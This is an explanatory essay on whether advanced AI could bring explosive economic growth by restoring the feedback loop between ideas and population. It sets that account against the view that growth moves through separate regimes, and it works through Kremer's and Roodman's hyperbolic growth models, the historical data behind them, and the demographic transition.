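# AI and explosive growth: a restored feedback loop between ideas and labour, or a new growth regime

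## Two accounts of how AI could speed up growth

Explosive growth means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson (2021) used this threshold to examine whether artificial intelligence could bring about such growth before 2100. The study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). For comparison, China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries.

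The growth rate of the world economy seems to have risen about a hundredfold over several thousand years, and it stopped rising in the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about why, and much of their disagreement about how AI would affect growth comes from these different explanations of the past.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation so that a rise means more output and not just higher prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts GWP at about $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice its 2000 level. GWP grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

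A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the number of years output takes to double if the rate holds. For a yearly rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% a year is about a third bigger, while one growing at 30% is almost fourteen times its original size. At 3%, reaching that size would take close to 90 years.

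Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. It is super-exponential when the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table below compares two imaginary economies that start at the same size and take 1,000 years to double for the first time. In the exponential economy, each later doubling also takes 1,000 years. In the super-exponential economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, a pattern borrowed from the population example in *1960* (2019), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex.

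| Output (start = 1) | Year reached, exponential economy | Year reached, super-exponential economy | Yearly growth during the next doubling, super-exponential economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 1000 | 1000 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 2000 | 1500 | 0.28% |
| 8 | 3000 | 1750 | 0.56% |
| 16 | 4000 | 1875 | 1.1% |
| 32 | 5000 | 1937 | 2.2% |

The exponential economy grows at 0.07% a year throughout. For more than a thousand years an observer would have trouble telling it apart from the super-exponential economy, which then grows much faster. The super-exponential economy doubles at ever shorter intervals as the year 2000 approaches, and at that date the formula gives infinite output. A curve of this type is called hyperbolic. Because resources are finite, it can at best describe a real economy's growth up to some point. In some other models of super-exponential growth, the growth rate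 rises without limit but is finite in every year, so output never becomes infinite.

Growth is "explosive" when it is very fast and "super-exponential" when its rate rises over time. An economy growing at a steady 40% a year would be growing explosively, but only exponentially. If the growth rate of the medieval world economy was rising slowly from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, its growth was super-exponential but far from explosive.

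### The historical record

Roodman's GWP series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which he calculated by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. By 2019, GWP had grown about 46,000-fold, or between 15 and 16 doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken nearly 800 years, but the most recent one took 19 years.

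Davidson reports that in these data, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold increase in growth took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. However, the early figures are so uncertain that Davidson thinks growth may have been roughly constant between 5000 BCE and 1600.

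Data from the richest countries show no such acceleration in modern times. Economists call the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes the "frontier", and usually use the United States to represent them. Income per head at the frontier has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years. World output has grown somewhat faster because populations grew too, and because poorer countries could adopt techniques that richer ones had already developed. This catch-up growth helped GWP growth keep rising for decades after growth of income per head at the frontier had levelled off.

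The long record suggests that the growth rate rises over time, but growth has been steady for the last 150 years. The data for this recent period are much better, which is a good reason to rely on them when forecasting the next decade or so. But they cover only a small part of history, so a forecast for the rest of the century also needs some view of why growth accelerated and why the acceleration stopped.

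### Ideas, machines and workers

Growth theory treats output as the joint product of several inputs, usually labour (workers), capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and technology, which here means all the knowledge that lets people get more out of the same labour and capital. Two properties of each input matter here: whether more output leads to more of it, and whether many people can use the same unit of it at once.

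An input X is accumulable if its rate of increase, dX/dt, rises when output Y rises. Machines are the standard example, because a society that produces more can set more aside for building them, and the additional machines raise output again.

Machines alone cannot keep this going, because of diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops around the world. The early ones make people more productive, but once everyone has a laptop, another million adds next to nothing. Capital needs workers to use it, so if the number of workers does not rise with output, the loop between output and capital peters out.

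Ideas, unlike machines, are non-rival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. A machine installed in one factory can't be used in another, but every factory in the world can adopt the same new design for a solar panel. The economist Paul Romer based a theory of growth on this observation in 1990.

It means that an economy could double its output by building a second factory beside every existing one and staffing it with equally skilled workers. Nobody would have to invent anything again, because the old designs would serve the new factories too. If technology also improved until each factory made twice as much as before, output would be four times the original level, even though each input, including technology, had only doubled. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

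Increasing returns can make growth accelerate if all the inputs that produce them are accumulable. More output must lead to more machines, workers and ideas, and these must together raise output enough to make the next round of growth larger. But good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If this happens fast enough, growth does not accelerate even when every input is accumulable.

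For most of history labour was an accumulable input, because more food meant more surviving children. Until about 1800 most people lived only a little above subsistence, so extra output went mainly into extra people. Labour stopped being accumulable with the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries became richer, which Davidson dates to around 1880 in the leading economies. From then on, extra output in those countries made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous.

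### The restored-loop account

On the restored-loop account, the long acceleration came from an ideas feedback loop. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The economists Michael Kremer and David Roodman formally modelled versions of this loop. The demographic transition cut the link from output to people, and growth stopped speeding up soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. Supporters of this view therefore see the steady growth of the twentieth century as an interruption. AI could restore the link. If AI systems could do the work of people, in research as well as in production, then a richer world could build more of them, and labour could again grow with output. Slate Star Codex describes AI as a way to "convert money into researchers", which rising populations once did and modern economies do only weakly, by sending more people to college.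 Davidson makes the same argument with growth models and concludes that, by default, the loop should produce super-exponential growth again, as it did before.

### The new-regime account

On the new-regime account, economic history consists of separate periods, each with a growth rate that depends on how people live and produce. Growth jumps when one way of living replaces another, and AI would begin a new period whose growth rate can't be predicted from earlier trends. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, made the historical case for this view after reviewing estimates of premodern growth. He leaned towards reading the Industrial Revolution as a "phase transition", in which some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback started. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals and had almost no organised research. He thought that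 explaining faster growth in 1950 than in 10,000 BCE mainly by the larger number of people having ideas left out too much. He did not claim to have settled the matter, and considered the two readings of the past at least comparably plausible.

The new-regime account comes in two versions with very different implications for the future. In the series version, there have been several growth modes, long periods that each had a roughly constant growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted three modes, foraging, farming and industry, to two million years of world output. If growth has jumped twice, a third jump would not be surprising, and the earlier jumps give at least a rough idea of its size. Holden Karnofsky concluded in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that a history of this kind would still make explosive growth this century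 plausible, though he saw no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

In the single-step version, growth rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, perhaps slowly over the centuries from 1500 to 1900. A single jump gives no interval between jumps and no typical size, so this version gives no basis for predicting another, though it doesn't exclude one. Davidson points out that anyone who rules out another step would have to explain why growth could step up in the past but cannot do so again. He also thinks that defenders of the single-step version should probably allow for an earlier step around 10,000 BCE, when farming began. That would bring their view close to the series version.

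The two accounts disagree more about the past than about AI. Someone who believes in abrupt historical breaks can still accept that a world able to manufacture its own workers would grow faster and faster. Davidson, who gives the feedback loop an important role in long-run growth, accepts that important structural changes took place around the Industrial Revolution. A break in the historical record would remove one reason for confidence in the loop, the claim that it has already run for thousands of years and that its future behaviour can therefore be inferred from the past.

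### Rate and timing

The accounts differ on how fast growth would become. The restored-loop account implies that the growth rate keeps rising as output rises, until something limits it, such as a necessary task that machines cannot do or a shortage of physical resources. The series version of the new-regime account implies a jump to a new, roughly steady rate, which might be estimated from the size of earlier jumps. The single-step version does not specify a rate.

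In the restored-loop account, the date when growth speeds up depends on progress in AI, because the loop cannot close until machines can replace human workers across most of production and research. A supporter of the series version can estimate the date without knowing which technology will bring the change, by looking at how much the economy grew within each earlier mode before the next one began. The single-step version does not include a date.

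## How people and ideas made growth accelerate

The ideas feedback loop speeds up growth only if its links are strong enough to outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the crowding of land. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop as equations that can be used to calculate how strong the links must be.

### The loop in equations

Kremer begins with an economy that has only workers, land and technology:

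Y = A · P^(1−θ) · T^θ

Y is output, A is technology, P is population and T is land. The exponent θ (theta) is land's share, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on land. With θ at one third, 1% more people produce only about two thirds of 1% more output, because each of them has less land to work. The amount of land in the world is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Income per head is then

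Y/P = A · P^(−θ)

Better technology raises income per head, and crowding lowers it. Kremer thought one third was a generous estimate of θ, land's share of output, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop, and even very poor economies did some work outside agriculture, such as processing food and making clothes.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income per head is above a certain level, ȳ, the population grows, and when it is below that level the population shrinks. In Kremer's simplest version the population adjusts at once, so income per head always equals ȳ. This gives

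P = (A/ȳ)^(1/θ)

If θ is one third, population rises with the cube of technology, so doubling A supports eight times as many people. Population therefore grows 1/θ times as fast as technology.

The last equation describes where technology comes from:

dA/dt = k · A^φ · P^λ

Here the constant k measures how inventive the average person is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of more people. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. λ is lower if people often duplicate each other's work, and higher if they learn from one another or specialise. The exponent φ (phi), the research returns, describes how existing technology affects the search for more. When φ is 1, a population of fixed size raises technology by the same percentage every year. When φ is 0, the same population adds a fixed absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. When φ is negative,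 even the absolute amount shrinks as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, k · A^(φ−1) · P^λ. At subsistence, A equals ȳ · P^θ, and substituting this for A leaves a constant times P^(λ − θ(1−φ)). Population grows 1/θ times as fast as technology. Output grows at the same rate as population, because income per head does not change. So the growth rate g of both population and output is

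g = c · P^B, with B = λ − θ(1−φ)

where c is a constant and B is the curvature. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the population rises.

In the formula, one percent more people make λ percent more discoveries. But feeding them takes θ percent more technology, and each extra percent of technology lowers its growth rate by (1 − φ) percent. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than θ(1 − φ). If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows as the population rises.

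### How much acceleration the loop produces

The table gives B for several values of φ and θ, with λ equal to 1. A lower λ would reduce every entry by the same amount.

| Research returns (φ) | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| −2.1 | 0.69 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

In Kremer's simplest version, φ is 1. B is then also 1, whatever land's share is, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate. At φ = 0, ideas get harder to find in percentage terms, but B is still about two thirds or more, so growth accelerates strongly.

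The bottom row uses an estimate of 3.1, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues obtained from American data for 1930 to 2015. If land's share, θ, is 0.3, then B is 1 − 0.3 × 3.1, or 0.07. If θ is one third, B is slightly below zero. Whether growth accelerates at all therefore depends on a difference in land's share that is too small for anyone to measure in ancient economies.

In Kremer's data, world population grew about 106-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, from 4 million to 425 million. The growth rate should also have risen 106-fold if B were 1, but by only about 40% if B were 0.07, the positive value. In the same data, population grew about 55 times as fast in the sixteenth century as in the five thousand years after 10,000 BCE, so even the positive value would explain almost none of the acceleration.

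In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

One could reply that φ was higher in the past, when easy discoveries had not yet run out, so a modern estimate is a poor guide to its value among ancient farmers. Kremer's own reasoning makes this harder to accept. When discussing a different model, he doubted that one invention had become less likely to lead to another, since systematic science now plays a larger part in progress than tinkering does.

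A better reply is that capital makes crowding matter less. Kremer also considered an economy in which people add tools and buildings as output rises, so a growing population has more equipment even though it has less land per person. He illustrated this with a labour share of 0.6, a capital share of 0.3 and a land share of 0.1. In that economy B is 0.69 even with φ at −2.1, and it stays above zero unless φ falls below −9. The land share of 0.1 is an assumption, not a measurement, but the example shows that the modern estimate of φ does not by itself rule out acceleration.

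Kremer tried to find φ and λ by combining ancient and modern evidence. He assumed that B was 1 in the past, that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and that land's share is one third. Only φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2 fit all of these assumptions. With these values, ideas get harder to find, but a larger population more than makes up for it.

Kremer also considered whether technology might have sped up without any help from population. With λ set to 0 in his equations, φ would have to be about 4 to match the historical acceleration. Each doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not then rise by anything close to that much. He concluded that a model in which research needs people was more plausible.

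Garfinkel's other objection does not depend on the value of φ. From what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, he thinks the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to early growth. Farming populations also grew by clearing land, adopting crops and animals that other people already had, and acquiring more draught animals. These processes need not make growth accelerate. If farmers clear land in step with population while technology stays the same, twice as many people on twice as much land produce twice as much food, and the population can keep growing at a constant rate. To the extent that early growth came from such expansion, the ideas feedback loop explains less of it.

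### The population record

Kremer tested his prediction on world population over a million years, divided into 37 periods. The growth rate in a period rose by about half a percentage point for every additional billion people alive at its start, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model with B = 1 predicts. The slope was almost the same when he used only data from after 200 BCE. If technology had improved independently of population, the population at the start of a period should not have predicted how fast it then grew.

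Kremer then estimated the exponent B directly. Giving more weight to longer periods, he got 1.03 for the whole record and 1.22 when he stopped in 1960, before population growth began to slow. With equal weights, he got 1.43 and 0.91. He advised taking these figures "with a grain of salt", because a fairly wide range of exponents fitted the data almost equally well.

The early data are also very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Historians' estimates usually agree within about 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. A database built for climate research gives an uncertainty of 100% for population in 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Errors of this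 size can hide an acceleration or create one. Kremer's data show average growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. If the population in the year 1 was 75% higher than he assumed, the rates become about 0.043% and 0.038%, and the acceleration disappears. If it was lower, the acceleration becomes stronger. Kremer argued that random errors should work against his result, because underestimating the population in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast, and so makes small populations seem to grow quickly. This is a fair point about random errors, but it does not help if historians filled gaps in the record with their own ideas of how populations grow.

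### Five separated regions

The world as a whole offers only one history to compare with the theory. Comparing modern countries would not help much, because ideas cross borders. Belgium, in Kremer's example, is rich despite its small population because it can use technology from all over the world. A better test would compare places that could not learn from each other.

Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded land bridges. This almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five regions started with similar technology and the same population density, so larger regions had more people. His model predicts that these regions would advance faster.

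By 1500, the regions' technology ranked as predicted, in order of initial population. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions that still had people would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order. Including Flinders Island makes the chance 1 in 120.

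Kremer also used the model to calculate how densely populated each region should have been. He set the model's one free constant to match the Old World's density, so only the figures for the other regions test the model.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500, estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
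| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that population density hardly rose in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. Matching the Old World also requires an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as Kremer found in the world data. He suggested several possible reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa was counted as part of the Old World despite little contact across the Sahara.

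A more basic objection is that land area can affect technology even if the number of inventors stays the same. A larger landmass is likely to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. The Old World had wheat, cattle and horses, while mainland Australia had few plants or animals suitable for farming. Farming allows denser populations, towns and specialised crafts, so this difference could have produced the same ranking even if each region's initial population had no effect on its rate of invention. With so few regions, the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

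Tasmania is the hardest case for this objection to explain. The tools its people lacked were hunters' tools, which do not depend on domesticated species. Archaeological finds also show that Tasmanians had once made bone tools and then lost the ability. A small, isolated population may struggle even to preserve the knowledge it has. Kremer noted that his model, with such losses added, could produce societies that stagnate or die out, though he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

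### Roodman's curve

Kremer's simplest model treats income per head as fixed, so output and population always grow together. To include the industrial era, when incomes rose, a model needs to work with output itself. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used GWP, which he considered a better measure than population of the world's capacity to innovate. Without random events, and leaving out depreciation, his equation is

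g = c · Y^B

More output can feed back into every input, including technology. Roodman gives an example with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input, so output grows fourfold, to 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36.

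Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the curve to two thousand years of world population in 1960, before either model existed. They argued that exponential growth needs no interaction between people, because if two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, so does their total. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so the size of the whole population can affect how fast it grows. The researchers' fitted curve reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they presumably chose as a joke.

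To see why the curve reaches infinity, write x for Y^(−B), which gets smaller as output rises. If output grows at the rate c · Y^B, then x falls by the same amount, B · c, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a definite date, and when x is zero, output is infinite. Starting from output Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = (Y₀^(−B) − B · c · t)^(−1/B)

The part in brackets reaches zero after Y₀^(−B)/(B · c) years. Since the growth rate at the start is c · Y₀^B, this is the same as

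time left = 1/(B · g)

If an economy follows the curve exactly, its current growth rate and B determine how long it has left. An economy growing at 0.1% with a B of 0.55 has about 1,800 years. Halfway through that time, its growth rate will have doubled to 0.2%. The next table does the same calculation for an economy that starts at 3%.

| Curvature (B) | Effect of each doubling of output on the growth rate | Time left at 3% growth | Rise in output before growth reaches 30% |
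|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubles it | 33 years | 10-fold |
| 0.55 | raises it by 46% | 61 years | 66-fold |
| 0.07 | raises it by 5% | 476 years | about 200 trillion-fold |

A small positive B therefore makes growth hyperbolic in theory, but it would make little practical difference for centuries. A B of around 0.5 or more would bring explosive growth within a human lifetime, if the economy still followed the curve. Output would stay finite even without resource limits, because new inventions take time to spread.

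### Adding chance to the curve

Events such as the Black Death keep the world economy from growing along a smooth curve. If growth depends on the size of the economy, they also slow later growth, because a plague leaves fewer people to produce ideas. Kremer's statistical method gave each period a separate error and did not track how an early shock changed later growth. Roodman instead used the mathematics of random processes, which economists apply to share prices. In his model, random shocks hit the economy continuously, and each one changes the starting point for later growth. The model also includes a steady loss of productive capacity, for example as techniques are forgotten and buildings wear out.

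This approach suits historical data, in which the gaps between observations range from five thousand years to less than ten. It is also more precise. When Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories with a known B, estimates from his method had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. Starting from the GWP of 2019, output in Roodman's model almost certainly becomes infinite, although he had hoped that randomness would make this possible but not inevitable.

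For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047, sooner than the 61 years in the table would imply, because growth in recent decades has been slower than the curve predicts. He used one observation per decade after 1950, since yearly figures pick up short booms and recessions that may hide the long-term trend. Using yearly data lowered the estimate to 0.43. Extending the series back a million years gave 0.52 with yearly data and 0.63 with decade data. Roodman preferred to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because ideas may have spread quite differently before humans developed language.

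He also checked how much errors in the early figures might affect B. Cutting the oldest GWP estimates to a little over a third of their original value, with smaller cuts for later years, lowered B to 0.49. Multiplying the oldest figures by about 2.7, again with smaller changes for later years, raised it to 0.62. These checks show that B stays well above zero even if historians consistently overestimated or underestimated early output. They do not cover cases where one ancient figure is too high and the next too low, which could create a false acceleration between them.

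An estimate of B also implies how hard ideas are to find. Roodman derived an approximate formula for an economy in which all inputs can grow with output and research effort means money spent on research. In his formula, a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.2. When he adapted the modern American estimate to the same definition of research effort, he got a φ of −3, which corresponds to a B of about 0.15. Growth would still accelerate at that value, but much more slowly than the long record suggests. Either ideas were easier to find in the past, or something besides research sped up growth.

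When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with his fitted model, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The match is close, but the model was fitted to the same data. In a stricter test, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and then simulated the years to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, actual GWP was again above the 90th percentile. He took this as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern. The model describes the long rise in growth rates well, but industrialisation was more sudden than the model predicts.

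Roodman and Garfinkel also disagree about what a test of the theory should measure. Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, because any positive value makes growth accelerate and eventually reach a singularity. Rejecting a B of 1 does not count against his estimate of 0.55.

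He is right that acceleration does not require a B of 1. But Garfinkel also fitted a curve with a variable exponent to world population up to 1700, and his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady exponential growth and substantial acceleration. Estimates that clearly exclude zero rely partly on the growth of the last few centuries, which both sides accept and are trying to explain. Including those centuries makes sense when extending the long-term trend into the future. The earlier data matter most for finding out whether the loop was already speeding up growth before industry, but they are too unreliable to settle the question.

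## How falling birth rates stopped the acceleration

The ideas feedback loop speeds up growth only if extra output leads to extra people. In Western Europe this link weakened in the nineteenth century. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) compares population growth with growth in total output. Between 1500 and 1820, population grew about two thirds as fast as output. It grew 40% as fast between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% as fast between 1929 and 1990. Output was growing faster than before, and a rising share of this growth went into higher income per head.

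At first, rising incomes produced more people. Europeans married more, and better food lowered death rates. Fertility peaked in 1871 in England and Wales and in 1875 in Germany. In England, yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

After birth rates fell, new ideas still raised output, and a richer society could still pay for more machines, schooling and research. But the number of workers and inventors no longer rose with output, and machines alone could not keep growth accelerating.

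### Why richer societies had fewer children

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, published in a journal in 2001) explains the fall in fertility by rising wages. In its model, parents divide their time between paid work and raising children. A higher wage lets them afford more of everything, including children, but it also means they give up more pay for each hour of childcare. Very poor parents can also cover the cost of bare survival in fewer hours, which leaves more time for children. This last effect fades as wages rise, and the effect of lost pay becomes stronger than the effects that favour having children. Fertility therefore rises at first and later falls, while death rates fall throughout.

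Jones fitted the model to a few rough figures. In his fitted model, population growth is about zero at an income of $250 a head in 1990 dollars, about 1.8% at $2,800 to $4,500, and zero again at $50,000. He assumed the growth rates at the lowest and highest incomes, so the good fit is not independent evidence that income caused the decline in population growth.

Galor and Weil attributed the fall in birth rates to faster technological progress. They drew on an argument about farmers by the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if techniques stay the same for generations, but rapid change makes the parents' knowledge out of date and schooling more useful, because it helps people judge new methods. Parents then have fewer children and educate each one for longer.

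In this model, higher income raises fertility only while parents are close to subsistence. Above that level, parents spend a fixed share of their time on children, and only the pace of technological progress changes how they divide it between more children and more schooling. At first, a slowly growing population gradually speeds up invention. Once invention is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, educated people speed it up further. Population growth rises for a while because incomes are rising, then falls as parents choose more schooling.

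Schooling in England and Wales rose as this explanation requires, from an average of 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. But incomes rose over the same period, so these figures cannot show which of the two caused the fall in births.

Whether slower growth would raise birth rates depends on why they are low. If high income keeps fertility low, slower growth will not raise it, because people stay rich. If fast technological change keeps it low, slower change should raise it again. Davidson notes that this second effect would stabilise growth, because faster growth would reduce the number of future inventors and slower growth would increase it.

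The models also differ on what follows the transition. In Galor and Weil's model, progress accelerates as long as population is growing, even after fertility has fallen, and growth is constant only once population is. Populations in the leading countries kept growing after 1880, but income per head grew at a steady rate. This better fits the long-run behaviour of Jones's model, in which steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

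### Steady growth from more and more researchers

Models with this property are called semi-endogenous. They use the same equation for technology as the models of the loop, dA/dt = k · A^φ · X^λ, where X is the number of researchers. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = k · X^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise this rate and, if φ is below 1, more advanced technology lowers it. The rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λ · n and the bottom at (1 − φ) · g_A. Setting these equal gives

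g_A = λn / (1 − φ)

Growth tends to return to this rate. If technology advances faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the research workforce grows, and growth slows. The reverse happens if technology advances more slowly.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1 for the United States, with λ equal to 1. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) reports that their case studies give values of about −2. Using −2 for simplicity, if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 3% / 3, or 1% a year. After 70 years technology has doubled, and the world needs eight times as many researchers as at the start to keep technology growing at the same rate.

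Few countries have had populations growing at 3% a year for long. If researchers were a fixed share of a population growing by 1% a year, technology would grow by only a third of a percent a year. On these estimates, much of the growth of the past century must have come from moving a larger share of people into research and educating them better. That can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%. So the steady growth of the twentieth century may have been partly temporary, even though the formula describes a steady state.

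The research share also plays a large role in Jones's earlier model. In its simulation, the yearly number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, help from earlier discoveries for 4, and a larger share of resources going to inventors for 245. Jones attributed this last factor to better property rights, such as patents. However, he chose the shares to make the simulation match the population record, so the factor of 245 also includes the effects of causes the model leaves out.

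Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models partly because the main alternative, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, needs φ to be exactly 1. If φ is slightly higher, growth accelerates towards infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades. Economists have found no convincing reason why φ should be exactly 1. Semi-endogenous models work for any φ below 1, but they need the number of researchers to keep growing at a constant rate. Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth of income per head. He does not expect population to keep growing at that pace, so he thinks growth will most likely slow during this century without major advances in AI.

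### What happens when the population shrinks

A country needs slightly more than two births per woman to keep its population constant in the long run. In United Nations figures from 2019, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Many forecasters expect world population to level off at eight to ten billion. Jones pointed out that there is no sign in these figures that birth rates naturally stop falling at two per woman, and that world population could shrink rather than level off.

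The next table applies the equations from *The End of Economic Growth?* to three cases. Technology starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year, with φ = −2 and λ = 1.

| Number of researchers | Growth of technology after 100 years | Technology after 100 years | Later path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3% a year | 1% | 2.7 | grows by 1% a year |
| Stays constant | 0.25% | 1.59 | rises without limit, ever more slowly |
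| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.13% | 1.43 | levels off at 1.59 |

Growth slows but never stops if the number of researchers stays constant. If that number shrinks, technology never rises above a fixed level, because each generation of researchers is smaller than the last and faces harder problems. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. He calculated that income per head would end up 60% to 90% above its present level, depending on the values of φ and λ.

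The result holds even if ideas do not become harder to find. When φ is 1, a constant population produces constant growth forever, but if the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth still ends and income per head levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value.

Jones argued that a shrinking population would not get richer by inheriting more machines and buildings per person, because these wear out by 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations are likely to shrink by 1% a year at most. His calculation leads to stagnation only if the population keeps shrinking, which a recovery in fertility would prevent. He mentions research suggesting that birth rates could rise again as the position of women in society improves, and that groups with many children could come to make up more of the population.

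### Do the dates fit?

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| Fertility peaks in England and Wales, and in Germany | 1871 and 1875 |
| Demographic transition in the leading economies | about 1880 |
| Growth of income per head in the leading countries stops rising | about 1900 |
| Growth of world population peaks | 1960s |
| Growth of world income per head peaks | 1960s |
| GWP growth slows | after 1970 |

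In the leading countries, growth stopped rising about twenty years after fertility began to fall, roughly the time it takes for a smaller generation of children to become a smaller generation of workers. This timing is consistent with falling birth rates having stopped the acceleration, but one such sequence is weak evidence because much else changed in those decades.

The dates for the world as a whole fit less well. Slate Star Codex places the break in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. But a child not born in 1970 would not have become a researcher until the 1990s, and economic growth slowed at once. In figures Jones collected for his earlier paper, growth of world income per head fell from 3.1% a year in the 1960s to 2.1% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s, while population growth fell from 2.0% in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s. GWP growth therefore fell by about two percentage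 points over that period, and slower population growth directly accounts for about a tenth of the fall.

More plausibly, the loop broke in the leading countries around 1880, and catch-up growth elsewhere hid the effect for several decades. Poorer countries also imported modern medicine, and as Galor and Weil note, their populations grew faster than Europe's ever had. On this reading, the fertility explanation is consistent with the slowdown after 1970, but the timing of that slowdown does little to confirm it.

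Models that include the demographic transition also predict the timing poorly. Jones's simulation reproduces the order of events, an acceleration followed by falling fertility and slower growth, but world population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years late, and growth of income per head peaks around 2125, more than a century late. World population levels off at more than 25 billion in this simulation, which uses a φ of 0.5. When Jones lowered φ to 0, world population rose above 250 billion before levelling off.

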